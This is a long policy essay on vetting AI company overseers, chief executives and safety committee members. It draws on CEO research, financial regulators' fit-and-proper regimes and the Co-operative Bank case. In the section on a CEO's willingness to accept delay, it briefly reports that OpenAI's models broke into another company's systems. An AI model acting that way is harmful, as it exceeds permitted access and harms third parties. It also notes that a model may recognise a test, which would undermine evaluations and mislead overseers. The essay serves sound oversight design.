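The objection about hidden skill is weaker for overseers than for nurses. No one has had years of clear feedback on overseeing AI, so an overseer who cannot explain a strong feeling about a model probably doesn't have the nurses' kind of knowledge. An overseer also has to persuade colleagues, and can rarely do so without giving reasons. The other objections are stronger, and suggest that appointers should use tests of reasoning mainly to turn people down. Someone who contradicts themselves, ignores a strong test result or claims to be certain about everything is a bad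 choice for a safety committee. Appointers should give little weight to small differences in score among candidates who avoid these mistakes.

Once a member is appointed, the committee can start the forecasting record that was missing at selection. A member who privately answered five short-term questions a month would have 60 scored forecasts after a year and 180 after three. The committee's own staff should write the questions, because management could choose easy ones. Somebody outside the committee should keep the answers. Members will object that the forecasts could embarrass them or surface in a lawsuit. They should accept some of that risk, since they ask the company's engineers to put estimates in writing before every release.

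## Judging a chief executive

Overseers can only act on what they know, and the chief executive largely controls what reaches them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally makes management's final decision on a release and chooses many of the executives who prepare the evidence for it. If the chief executive leaves out a bad test result, even a committee of excellent members may approve a dangerous model. The board therefore has to assess the chief executive separately. It can at least watch them at work every month, whereas most board candidates are strangers.

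Chief executives also have a lot to gain from speed. An NDTV column published after Anthropic listed its shares put the wealth of each of its seven co-founders at about $20 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, which would leave Dario Amodei, the chief executive, with about $4 billion. If postponing a model cut the share price by 10%, he would lose about $400 million of his own money and his chosen causes would lose about $1.6 billion. The pledge weakens his personal motive to rush, but if he expects his donations to save lives, he still has a reason to keep the share price up. Sam Altman may soon face similar pressure, since OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

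### Four qualities and the evidence for them

People who discuss these jobs usually ask for technical depth, candour with the board, willingness to accept the losses that delay brings, and the ability to run a very large business.

Amodei's technical depth is easy to document. He was a senior research scientist at Google and then a vice president of research at OpenAI, and he helped develop the use of human feedback in training, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Altman came to OpenAI from Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, so he has to rely more on his research leaders. But a career history doesn't show whether someone has kept up with the research. A board can ask the chief executive to explain, with no staff in the room, which result is the strongest reason against the next release. The head of testing can then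 tell the board what the chief executive left out.

A reputation for honesty is poor evidence of candour. The board needs cases in which it can compare what the chief executive said with a document. Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which draws on interviews with about 260 people, describes a possible one. After OpenAI agreed a deal with Microsoft in 2019, some members of Amodei's team at OpenAI thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the episode. Members of that team later founded a rival company, so their recollection needs checking. A director could have checked it at the time by comparing the contract with Altman's messages to staff. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

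A chief executive's willingness to accept delay is clearest when nothing has forced the delay. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real disadvantage to its competitive position. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman has also said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security. If those accounts are accurate, the company gave up a good deal. But OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems that summer, and carrying on as before would have hurt the company too. A chief executive who held back a model over one doubtful test result, with no incident in the news, would have given the board stronger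 evidence.

The chief executive of an advanced AI company now manages enormous sums. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (2026), and OpenAI aims to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. Financial skill matters for safety because a company that is running out of cash will struggle to postpone a product. The best evidence is how the chief executive's past budgets compared with actual spending, and whether capable people stay.

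Altman and Dario Amodei each share the running of their company with another executive. Daniela Amodei oversees Anthropic's core operations, and in late 2025 its chief technology officer reported to her. Brockman has taken over much of the daily management at OpenAI, according to reporting by The Verge, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A board should therefore assess the two people at the top together, including whether the second would tell it about a mistake by the first. It should also interview senior staff who leave, whatever their reasons, because they may speak more freely on the way out. India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including that of David Robinson, the safety lead.

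### The founders as stewards

Anthropic's prospectus offers a reason to trust its leaders with unusual power. It calls the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and counts a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture among the company's main advantages, according to The Straits Times.

The founders' history gives this claim some support. They left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and have stayed together for more than five years. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. In November 2023 he rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the founders hold the decisive votes on general shareholder matters, they can turn down a profitable release without fearing an investor revolt.

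Ben & Jerry's accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the ice cream maker's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the brand's political activism. The dispute shows what founders may fear from ordinary owners. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, that draws lessons from Ben & Jerry's for AI companies. By Fortune's count, only three for-profit companies have ever given the people who protect their mission the power to override investors, and the arrangement has broken down at two of them.

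The NDTV column takes the opposing view that the founders probably think alike, because they all believe that AI may bring disaster and that Anthropic has a special role in preventing it. Former employees told the columnist that the prevailing view of this risk was hard to challenge among staff. The founders' fortunes also depend on the same share price. Seven founders who share these beliefs and this financial interest may not provide much more of a check than one.

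Suppose each founder has a 70% chance of judging a release correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of the seven will be right about 87% of the time, compared with 70% if they always agree. Any four of them can decide how to cast the controlling vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and two of the seven are brother and sister.

A sincere mission can also become an excuse. According to the column, Facebook (now Meta) changed its news feed in 2013 in a way that amplified divisive posts, while announcing that it was showing people better content. The company kept citing its mission of connecting people as it looked for ways to keep them scrolling. Anthropic's founders say they must build powerful systems quickly to keep less careful companies from leading the field. That may be true, but they could use the same argument to justify almost any release.

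The founders' departure from OpenAI is good evidence that they were once willing to give something up over a disagreement. But they were opposing other people's decisions then, and must now be willing to oppose their own. Anthropic issued the founders' special share only at its listing, so outsiders have had little chance to see whether the founders would use it against Amodei. Anthropic's directors could ask each founder for a written example of a decision he or she got Amodei to reverse. The stewardship argument is a reasonable case for shielding a careful chief executive from impatient shareholders, but it gives no reason to excuse him from the board's scrutiny.

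### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has no founders' share, and the Foundation can replace the directors who appoint Altman. Shared belief is still a concern, because Altman and Brockman write policy together and Brockman manages much of the company. The essay argues for common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's directors should ask Altman what he would delay if no rival agreed to do the same.

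Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has the clearest scientific record of these leaders. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. But DeepMind is part of Google, so his willingness to delay a launch matters little if his superiors can overrule him. Alphabet's directors should ask him, without his superiors present, when he last objected to a launch and what happened next.

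Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta as a public company since 2012, which is ample evidence that he can manage a large business. His response to criticism looks worse, given the history of the news feed and Meta's long resistance to shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. His directors can outvote him on the board, but he holds enough shareholder votes to replace them afterwards.

Elon Musk's problem is limited time, because he runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI. His directors need to know how many hours a month he spends on xAI's safety decisions and who makes them when he is busy. One of his social media posts can move Tesla's share price, so they should also ask whether anyone checks his public claims about AI systems before he makes them.

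### What predicts a successful chief executive

*Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) uses an unusually detailed set of assessments. Between 2000 and 2006, the consulting firm ghSMART interviewed 316 candidates to lead companies that private investors were considering investing in. Each interview lasted four hours and covered the candidate's life from childhood, and the interviewer then graded 30 characteristics. The companies hired or kept 224 of the candidates. Investors later rated 81 of these for the researchers, 37 as successful, 30 as unsuccessful and 14 as mixed.

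The grades mostly reflected general ability and whether a person was stronger at getting things done or at dealing with people. In buyouts, where investors take over an established company, a candidate one standard deviation higher in general ability was about 28 percentage points more likely to succeed. Being one standard deviation higher in execution skill added 13 to 36 points, depending on the analysis. Listening, teamwork and openness to criticism showed no clear benefit. At younger companies backed by venture capital, general ability did not reliably predict success, and good team players did somewhat worse.

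These effects are large, but the sample is small and imperfect. Promising companies may attract a certain kind of leader, which would make that leader's traits look more useful than they are. Kaplan and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their main results but could not rule it out. AI companies resemble both groups, since they are young and uncertain but already very large.

The interviews were least informative about honesty. Grades for integrity and work ethic were the highest on average and varied least between candidates. None of the buyout chief executives whom investors later rated had scored below an A− for integrity. Even a four-hour interview is therefore unlikely to show a board whether someone will be candid.

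*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2015) extended the work to more than 2,500 assessments, about 31% of them for chief executive positions. It found four main dimensions: general ability, execution, charisma and strategic skill. Executives whose profile resembled a typical chief executive's were more likely to become one later. For each type of job, the people hired had better interpersonal skills than the candidates as a whole. Since such skills had not predicted success in the earlier study, Chicago Booth's *What are the four characteristics that predict a CEO?* (2016) warned that charm may sway boards too often. This warning relies on both studies, and the earlier one, which measured success, was much smaller.

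### Skill and luck in company results

Boards tend to judge a sitting chief executive by the company's results. Researchers have estimated how much of the variation in return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns) is associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. Many estimates of the chief executive's share are near 15%.

Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the apparent effect of chief executives on firms' results was chance. He studied the 1,500 largest US firms from 1993 to 2012 and found that chief executives accounted for 17.7% of the variation in results (Carrier Management, 2015). He then replaced the real results with random numbers and repeated the calculation 100 times. Chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, but they still seemed to account for 13.3% of the variation on average. Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the upper end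 of the range from these trials, and concluded that only 3.9% was clearly distinguishable from luck.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated his work and reached a different conclusion.

| Analysis | Chief executives' share, real results | Chief executives' share, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, 2014 | 17.7% | 13.3% |
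| Quigley and Graffin, similar method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method with a standard correction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Random numbers produce an apparent effect because the method calculates a separate average for every chief executive, and averages pick up noise. Quigley and Graffin's data had 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so there were 2,228 more chief executives than companies. In random numbers, those extra averages should explain about 2,228 ÷ 20,348 = 11% of the variation by chance, which matches their simulation. Real results contain less noise than random numbers, so subtracting the whole 11% removes too much. Their multilevel model, which treats chief executives as grouped within companies and companies within industries, deals with the problem more directly.

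In *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) replied that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect of chief executives was almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method he used. His first simulation had treated each year's luck as separate, but luck can carry over from one year to the next. A long boom in demand for AI, for example, would make whoever was in charge look good. A 2022 replication of a different method, listed in FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, again found a large effect, so the dispute remains open.

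Even on Quigley and Graffin's figures, boards should be patient. In their multilevel model, return on assets has a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points between chief executives, and about 5.7 points from year to year for other reasons. If those yearly variations are independent, differences between chief executives explain only about 46% of the variation in two-year averages and about 68% in five-year averages.

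*Do CEOs Matter?*, by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, avoided some of these difficulties by studying illness at 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. When a chief executive spent five to seven days in hospital, profitability fell by 7% that year, according to INSEAD (2020). Illness among other senior executives had no similar effect. The fall was larger at growing firms and at firms that depended on skilled staff. Both descriptions fit AI companies, although most of the Danish firms were far smaller. The study shows that firms do worse when they lose their chief executive for a while, but it doesn't show how to choose a good one.

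All this research measures commercial success. A chief executive who skipped a safety test and happened to cause no harm would count as a success in these studies. The traits that helped in buyouts could even be dangerous at an AI company. One was keeping commitments, which ghSMART defined as getting the job done "no matter what". Openness to criticism did not predict profitable deals, but an AI company needs a chief executive who will listen when an engineer finds a flaw the week before a launch. Boards can use this evidence to judge whether a candidate could run the business, but they need other evidence of how the person would handle danger.

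### A procedure for the board

The board should first write down what it expects of the chief executive, before the appointment if possible. The document should list what the chief executive must report without being asked, such as a breach of a security boundary, a weakened safeguard or an objection by the head of safety to a release. Each item needs a deadline in hours or days. The document should also state which failures would lead to dismissal, so that directors do not have to invent a standard during a crisis.

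Someone without close ties to the chief executive has to run the assessment. At Anthropic the chair of the board is the chief executive's sister, so the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, would be a better choice.

Directors need direct access to staff below the chief executive. They should meet the heads of safety, security and testing several times a year without other managers present, and should also meet some junior engineers of their own choosing. The chief executive should not be able to dismiss those three heads or cut their pay without the board's consent. Directors should ask for documents and dates, because staff may not repeat a complaint in public. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, told the board about problems with Altman's management but was later the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return.

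A log of promises and results gives the board a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The board's secretary should enter each promise when the chief executive makes it, along with a date and the evidence that would settle whether it was kept. The public statements below show why these details matter. Perplexity, in the second row, measures how well a model predicts text.

| Statement | What the board should pin down | Possible check |
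|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will revise its Preparedness Framework (August 2026) | The date, and which decisions must wait for the new text | The version in force on that date |
| OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity (November 2026) | How often, and measured on which text | Internal test records |
| OpenAI's September pause had a real competitive cost (November 2026) | Which work stopped, and for how long | Computing records for those weeks |
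| Anthropic's founders will give 80% of their equity to philanthropy | The deadline, and whether they can change their minds | Records of share transfers |

Missed promises are normal in a fast-moving company, and a chief executive who never misses one may be promising too little. The board learns more about candour by recording who raised each failure first than by counting missed promises. If directors repeatedly discover problems that the chief executive already knew about, they have evidence of concealment even when each problem was small.

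The board's own staff should also check a random sample of the chief executive's important statements against contracts, test results and accounts. If one in ten of these statements is misleading, checking three each quarter gives about a 72% chance of catching at least one within a year, and checking five gives about an 88% chance. The sample has to be random so that the chief executive cannot predict which statements will be checked. An error may be honest, so the checker should first ask where the chief executive got the information.

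Finally, the board needs named successors, because directors who have nobody ready will be tempted to accept weak explanations. Bennedsen and colleagues concluded from their hospital study that contingency plans are valuable. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, companies kept 93% of the existing chief executives whom ghSMART assessed but hired only 45% of the other candidates, although those already in the job did no better once the researchers allowed for ability. One person, who at OpenAI could be Brockman, should be ready to take over at once if the chief executive falls ill. Brockman would be a poor replacement if the board dismissed Altman over a decision the two had made together, so the directors also need someone who took no part in it. Both successors should have agreed in advance to serve and already know the company's main safety problems and the staff who work on them.

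## Formal vetting of candidates

In most industries, nobody outside a company checks whether its directors are up to the job. In banking, however, a supervisor does so before or soon after they take office, through a "fit and proper" assessment. None of the main AI rules in force or agreed by December 2026 includes such a check. Two of them, the EU's code of practice and the White House accord, call for a committee or similar body to oversee dangerous models, but neither specifies what that body's members must know or be able to do.

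### What the AI rules require

The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed rules on oversight. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused to sign the code.

Under this chapter, a large company should make a board committee or a separate independent body responsible for overseeing severe risks from its models. The company should also give people with such responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, so a safety committee could cite the code when asking for its own experts. But the chapter sets no standard of competence for the committee's members. It refers to "suitable" executives and independent bodies without explaining what makes them suitable.

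Directors can vote on releasing a model without technical skill, knowledge of the risk or a background check. Standards are clearer for people below the board. The teams that test models should have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which they can show with a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a widely used testing method they developed, or three years of directly relevant work. Employees who could copy or alter an unreleased model need a background check.

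American rules also leave overseers' competence to the companies. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would replace much of the state legislation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on oversight | Competence standard for overseers | Competence standard for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | A board committee or independent body oversees severe risks | None | Testers inside and outside the company |
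| California SB 53 | In force | The company publishes its internal governance practices | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | None | Outside auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An independent board committee receives reports from staff and outside auditors | None | None |
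| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The company publishes its internal governance practices; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | None | Auditors and verifiers |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three state laws share a template. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their internal governance controls, which ZwillGen lists among California's requirements. A company could meet this requirement by describing a safety committee whose members know nothing about AI.

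Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. Each agreed to have an independent committee of its board oversee safety controls and receive the auditors' reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is one page long and has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so the evidence these committees receive may differ from company to company.

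Legislators have paid more attention to the auditors than to the directors. According to CNHI, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected during debate on SB 315 that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could do the work. The same objection applies equally to the directors who will read the audits, but the law does not address it.

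California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, took the same approach. It would have let private organisations certify AI developers after the state checked those organisations' plans and independence from the industry. California has since enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. It would require auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would need to prove its independence from the AI industry and detail its staff's technical qualifications. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was still in committee and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

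This bill offers the clearest opportunity to check overseers, because verifiers would judge whether a developer's governance is good enough to control catastrophic risk. A verifier could find the governance inadequate if the safety committee can't understand a test report. But the bill doesn't tell verifiers to examine the committee's members, and many would probably check only that a committee exists and meets.

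### What company law asks of directors

American company law relies mainly on disclosure. A listed company must describe each director's work over the past five years and the experience, qualifications or skills that led it to conclude that the person should serve. Anthropic has had to do this for its directors since its listing, but not for the trustees who elect most of them. OpenAI is still private and has no such duty. These descriptions show shareholders what a company values, but nobody checks the claims, and a phrase as vague as "extensive leadership experience" can satisfy the rule.

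The closest thing to a legal definition of an expert director comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A listed company must disclose whether the committee that oversees its accounts has at least one "audit committee financial expert", and explain why if it doesn't. Under the definition adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, this person must have all of the following:

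- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements;
- the ability to assess how the company applies those principles to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's own, or of actively supervising people who do;
- an understanding of internal controls over financial reporting;
- an understanding of what an audit committee does.

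The definition would transfer well to AI. An "AI safety expert" on a board would understand security controls, the committee's powers and how companies test for dangerous abilities. They would also be able to judge whether a test supports the claim management bases on it, and would have carried out or supervised comparable tests. The weak point is that supervising counts as experience. The SEC had proposed a narrower definition, but widened it after companies complained that too few people would qualify, and a former chief executive who once supervised a finance chief can now count as an expert. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) found that share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to their audit committees, but not when they appointed people who met only the wider definition. An AI rule would need to exclude executives whose only relevant experience is having had a testing team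 under them.

In March 2022 the SEC proposed a similar rule for cybersecurity, under which companies would disclose which directors had expertise in it. The final rule, of July 2023, dropped this requirement because the SEC accepted that managers do most of the cybersecurity work and that directors with broad experience of risk can often oversee them without being specialists. Companies must instead describe the relevant expertise of the managers responsible for cybersecurity. This is reasonable for a retailer or an airline, but less so for an AI developer, whose expert managers usually want to release the product.

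According to Crowell & Moring, an advisory committee recommended in 2025 that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. Investors would learn about the boards' procedures, but not whether the directors understand what they oversee.

### How the European Central Bank assesses a director

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and decides whether the directors they choose are suitable. It works with national supervisors under national laws that implement EU rules, so details vary between countries. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments*, last thoroughly revised in 2021, sets out the criteria.

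The bank first assesses its own candidate. It sends the national supervisor a CV, a long questionnaire, evidence about any criminal record, a list of the candidate's interests and other commitments, and an account of what the person would add to the board. Supervisors then examine the following five matters.

**Experience.** The guide gives thresholds above which supervisors presume that a candidate has enough:

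| Position | Recent practical experience |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10 years in banking or financial services, much of it in senior management |
| Other executive director | 5 years in senior management in banking or financial services |
| Chair of the board | 10 years of relevant work, much of it in senior management, plus significant theoretical knowledge of banking |
| Other non-executive director | 3 years of relevant high-level management, including theoretical knowledge of banking |

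A candidate who falls short can still pass if the bank justifies the choice, for example by explaining that its board lacks a computer security specialist. All candidates need a basic understanding of banking.

These thresholds are better for finding files that need a closer look than for measuring quality, since years of experience barely predict performance in other jobs. They would also be hard to copy for AI. Large language models did not exist in their present form ten years before December 2026, and few people outside the leading companies have even three years of senior work on the most advanced ones. An AI standard would be better based on what candidates can explain and which tests they have run or checked.

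**Reputation.** Supervisors look at criminal convictions, regulatory penalties and pending proceedings. They consider how serious each matter was, how long ago it happened and how the person has behaved since. Neither skill nor a minor role can make up for a bad reputation.

**Conflicts of interest and independence of mind.** The candidate declares personal, business, financial and political ties. A conflict doesn't automatically disqualify the candidate, but the bank has to show how it will prevent the conflict from affecting decisions. Independence of mind is a separate requirement, which EU guidelines describe as the courage to challenge colleagues' proposals and the ability to question executives and resist groupthink. A director can lack it without having any ties, or have it despite several, and supervisors find it much harder to document than ties.

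**Time commitment.** EU law limits directors of significant banks to one executive and two non-executive directorships, or to four non-executive ones. Directorships within one group count as one. The bank must also estimate how many days a year the job will take, and the candidate must show they have that time, with some to spare for a crisis.

**Collective suitability.** The bank compares what its directors know with what the board needs to know, usually in a grid with a row for each subject, and explains which gap the candidate fills. Supervisors can use this comparison to question an appointment even when the candidate is individually competent. For example, adding a fifth lawyer, however good, may leave the board still unable to understand the bank's trading losses.

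Supervisors normally interview a new chief executive or chair of an independent bank or of the leading bank in a group. They interview other candidates if they have doubts after reading the file. The interview covers the candidate's experience and knowledge of the bank. If concerns remain, supervisors can hold another interview about only those concerns.

The ECB can then approve the candidate, refuse, or approve with binding conditions, such as giving up another directorship or completing a course by a certain date. The approval fails if the candidate doesn't meet them. The ECB can also impose reporting duties or make non-binding recommendations, and it can reopen an approval when new facts come to light.

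In most years the ECB has handled more than 2,000 proposed appointments and formally refused very few. This could mean that banks have learned to choose well, that weak candidates withdraw once supervisors start asking difficult questions, or that supervisors are too lenient. We can't tell which from the refusal rate alone, so a similar vetting process for AI companies should also publish the number of withdrawals and conditions imposed, without names.

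### The British system of personal responsibility

In 2016 the UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks, and later extended it to most other financial firms. After the 2008 crisis, regulators had struggled to punish senior bankers, who could claim that a failure was somebody else's job. Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

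The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority approve people before they take up the most important roles. These include the chief executive, the chair of the board and the chairs of its main committees, but not ordinary non-executive directors, whom the firm itself has to assess. Each year, firms also certify staff who could do serious harm, such as some traders.

If OpenAI were a British bank, a regulator would have had to approve Zico Kolter as chair of its Safety and Security Committee, while Paul Christiano could have joined as an ordinary member on the company's own assessment. A vetting system for AI companies should not copy this distinction between chairs and ordinary members, because the committee is small and the member who best understands the evidence may have as much influence as the chair. The written statement of responsibilities would be more useful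 to copy. It would specify, for example, who on the committee must be told about a security breach and who must check that the company has met a condition for restarting a training run.

British ministers have decided that the regime costs firms too much. In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators proposed reforms intended to halve the burden. The Treasury wanted to require advance approval for fewer roles, shorten the legal deadline for a decision from three months to two, and take the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could simplify them. The regulators planned to settle their first changes in 2026, but the larger changes needed new legislation.

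A British firm can let someone fill an unexpected vacancy for up to 12 weeks without approval. Under the old rule, the regulator had to approve a permanent replacement within that time, which was often too short. The regulators proposed that the firm should only have to apply for approval within 12 weeks, and that the stand-in could continue until they decided. A vetting system for AI companies would need a similar rule, or a board might keep a chief executive it no longer trusted because the successor had not yet been vetted. Better still, the board could have a possible successor vetted before any vacancy arises.

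### How Paul Flowers passed

Paul Flowers was a Methodist minister and former local councillor who became chair of Britain's Co-operative Bank in 2010. The bank belonged to a group of consumer cooperatives whose members elected many of its leaders, and Flowers had risen through that system. He had worked in banking for only about four years, at NatWest, some four decades earlier.

The Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, interviewed Flowers for about 90 minutes before approving him as chair, although it knew he had little relevant experience. Clive Adamson, one of the interviewers, later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator had seen the chair's main task as leading the board, and had required two deputy chairs with financial experience to support him. The committee also heard that Flowers had done well in psychometric tests when the bank selected him.

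In the ECB's terms, the regulator let the board's collective suitability make up for a gap in the chair's own knowledge. That can be sensible for an ordinary director, but Flowers had to run the meetings himself, even if the deputies could advise him. A chair decides what the board discusses, how long it spends on each item and whether an executive has answered the question, and can't do any of these well without understanding the business.

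In 2013 the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of the capital it needed, and it nearly collapsed. That November, the Treasury Committee asked Flowers how large the bank's total assets were. He said about £3 billion, but the true figure was about £47 billion. Newspapers soon reported that he had bought illegal drugs, and he later pleaded guilty to possessing them. The drug scandal attracted far more attention, but his answer about the assets better shows what went wrong with his approval, since the interviewers could have asked him the same question in 2010.

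In a 2014 review, Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant, reported that the bank's executives had failed to manage capital and risk prudently and that its board had failed to oversee them. Many of the losses came from loans the bank took on when it merged with the Britannia Building Society in 2009, before Flowers became chair. A better chair could not have undone the merger but might have discovered its cost sooner. Under Flowers, the bank also spent a long time trying to buy more than 600 branches from Lloyds, a much larger bank, before giving up in 2013.

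The Financial Conduct Authority banned Flowers from the industry in 2018 for misusing his work telephone and email account, not for failing to understand the bank. Vetting systems tend to catch misconduct more readily than incompetence because a regulator can prove misconduct from records. Incompetence is a matter of opinion unless somebody asked the candidate factual questions and recorded the answers.

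The case suggests some rules for AI companies. Interviewers should ask about the company itself, including a few basic facts that any serious candidate would have learned. Nobody should chair a safety committee unless they can understand the evidence it reviews, however strong the other members are. If the assessor approves an ordinary member because a colleague has the missing knowledge, the approval should be reviewed when that colleague leaves.

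### An AI version, worked through

Suppose a developer of advanced AI wants to appoint Helen Osei, an invented candidate, to its safety committee as an ordinary member. She spent nine years leading a national agency's response to cyberattacks. The committee already has a specialist in AI testing and a lawyer, but nobody who has managed an emergency.

The assessor first reads the candidate's file. It contains her CV, a list of her and her husband's financial interests, her commitments for the next year, and the names of five people who have worked with her, two of whom disagreed with her on an important decision. It also contains the committee's grid of skills and three documents she wrote during past incidents, with secret details removed. Two assessors then interview her, using the same core questions they ask every candidate, and score her answers separately before comparing scores.

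| Matter | What the file contains | What the assessors ask | What they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Long record in computer security; no work on training or testing AI models | What would you need to know before relying on this two-page test report? | She asks how long the model had and which tools it could use. She doesn't think of asking whether the model recognised the test, and admits that she wouldn't know how to check |
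| Reputation | An inquiry criticised her agency for warning hospitals too late about an attack | When did you know, and whom did you tell? | Her answer matches the inquiry's timeline, which records that she had pressed for an earlier warning |
| Conflicts of interest | She advises a cloud company that rents computing to the developer, and holds options on its shares | What would you lose if the developer halved its training next year? | Her fees might end and her options would fall in value |
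| Independence of mind | She claims to have opposed a minister who wanted to keep a damaged network running | Can we see what you wrote before the minister decided? | Her memo predates the decision and recommends a shutdown |
| Time | Existing work takes 190 days a year | What would you give up during a long incident? | She has no good answer |
| Fit with the committee | No other member has led an emergency response | How would you explain a halted release to staff and customers? | She has a workable plan for the first two days |

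The new post would take the candidate about 50 days a year: 24 for regular meetings and preparation, 16 for four long risk reports, and 10 for incidents. Together with her other work, that makes 240 days, but a year has about 220 working days. Her consulting takes 60 of the 240. Giving it up would cut her total to 180, leave 40 days for a crisis, and remove the worst of her conflict of interest.

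The assessors approve her on four conditions:

1. Before she takes her seat, she ends the consulting contract and gives up the options.
2. Within three months she completes training in how companies test AI models, and then finds the main weaknesses in a test report she has not seen before.
3. If the committee loses its testing specialist, it tells the assessor within a week and appoints another within 90 days. Until then, it hires an outside specialist who does not report to management.
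4. The assessor reviews her attendance and her written questions to management after a year.

Each condition has a date or event and a way to check it. A condition such as "She should develop her understanding of AI" would be too vague for anyone to tell whether she had met it. The training condition carries a risk, because she will vote for up to three months before anyone knows whether she can meet it. The assessors accept this risk because two colleagues can already challenge the technical evidence or the legal reasoning, and because she noticed the limits of her own knowledge. If she had been a candidate for chair, they should have made her pass the test first.

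The assessors would have refused her if the memo had come after the minister's decision, because the problem would then have been her honesty, which no training course can fix. Vaguer signs of a problem should count for less. If one reference called her difficult, for example, the assessors would need to find out whether she had been rude to staff or had delayed a project for a good reason.

### Who could run the assessment

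A regulator would have the most authority. It could demand documents, penalise false answers and keep an unsuitable person out. Its main practical difficulty would be hiring technical staff. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that the market for technical talent willing to work in government was extremely tight. They wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, deciding quickly and paying far more than government normally does.

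Vetting overseers would need only a small part of such a staff. If five companies each had a dozen overseers, who served for four years on average, about 15 candidates would come up each year. If two assessors each spent ten days on every candidate, the work would take 300 working days a year, or about one and a half full-time posts. Finding assessors who have no ties to the candidates would be harder. Christiano, for example, also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the center ran the assessments, his colleagues there would have to decide whether he was fit to oversee OpenAI.

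Political control is a more serious objection. A government that approves overseers can also reject people who criticise it, or favour those who will tolerate dangerous military uses of AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license verifiers. If the same official could also veto directors, the Secretary could influence much of a company's independent oversight.

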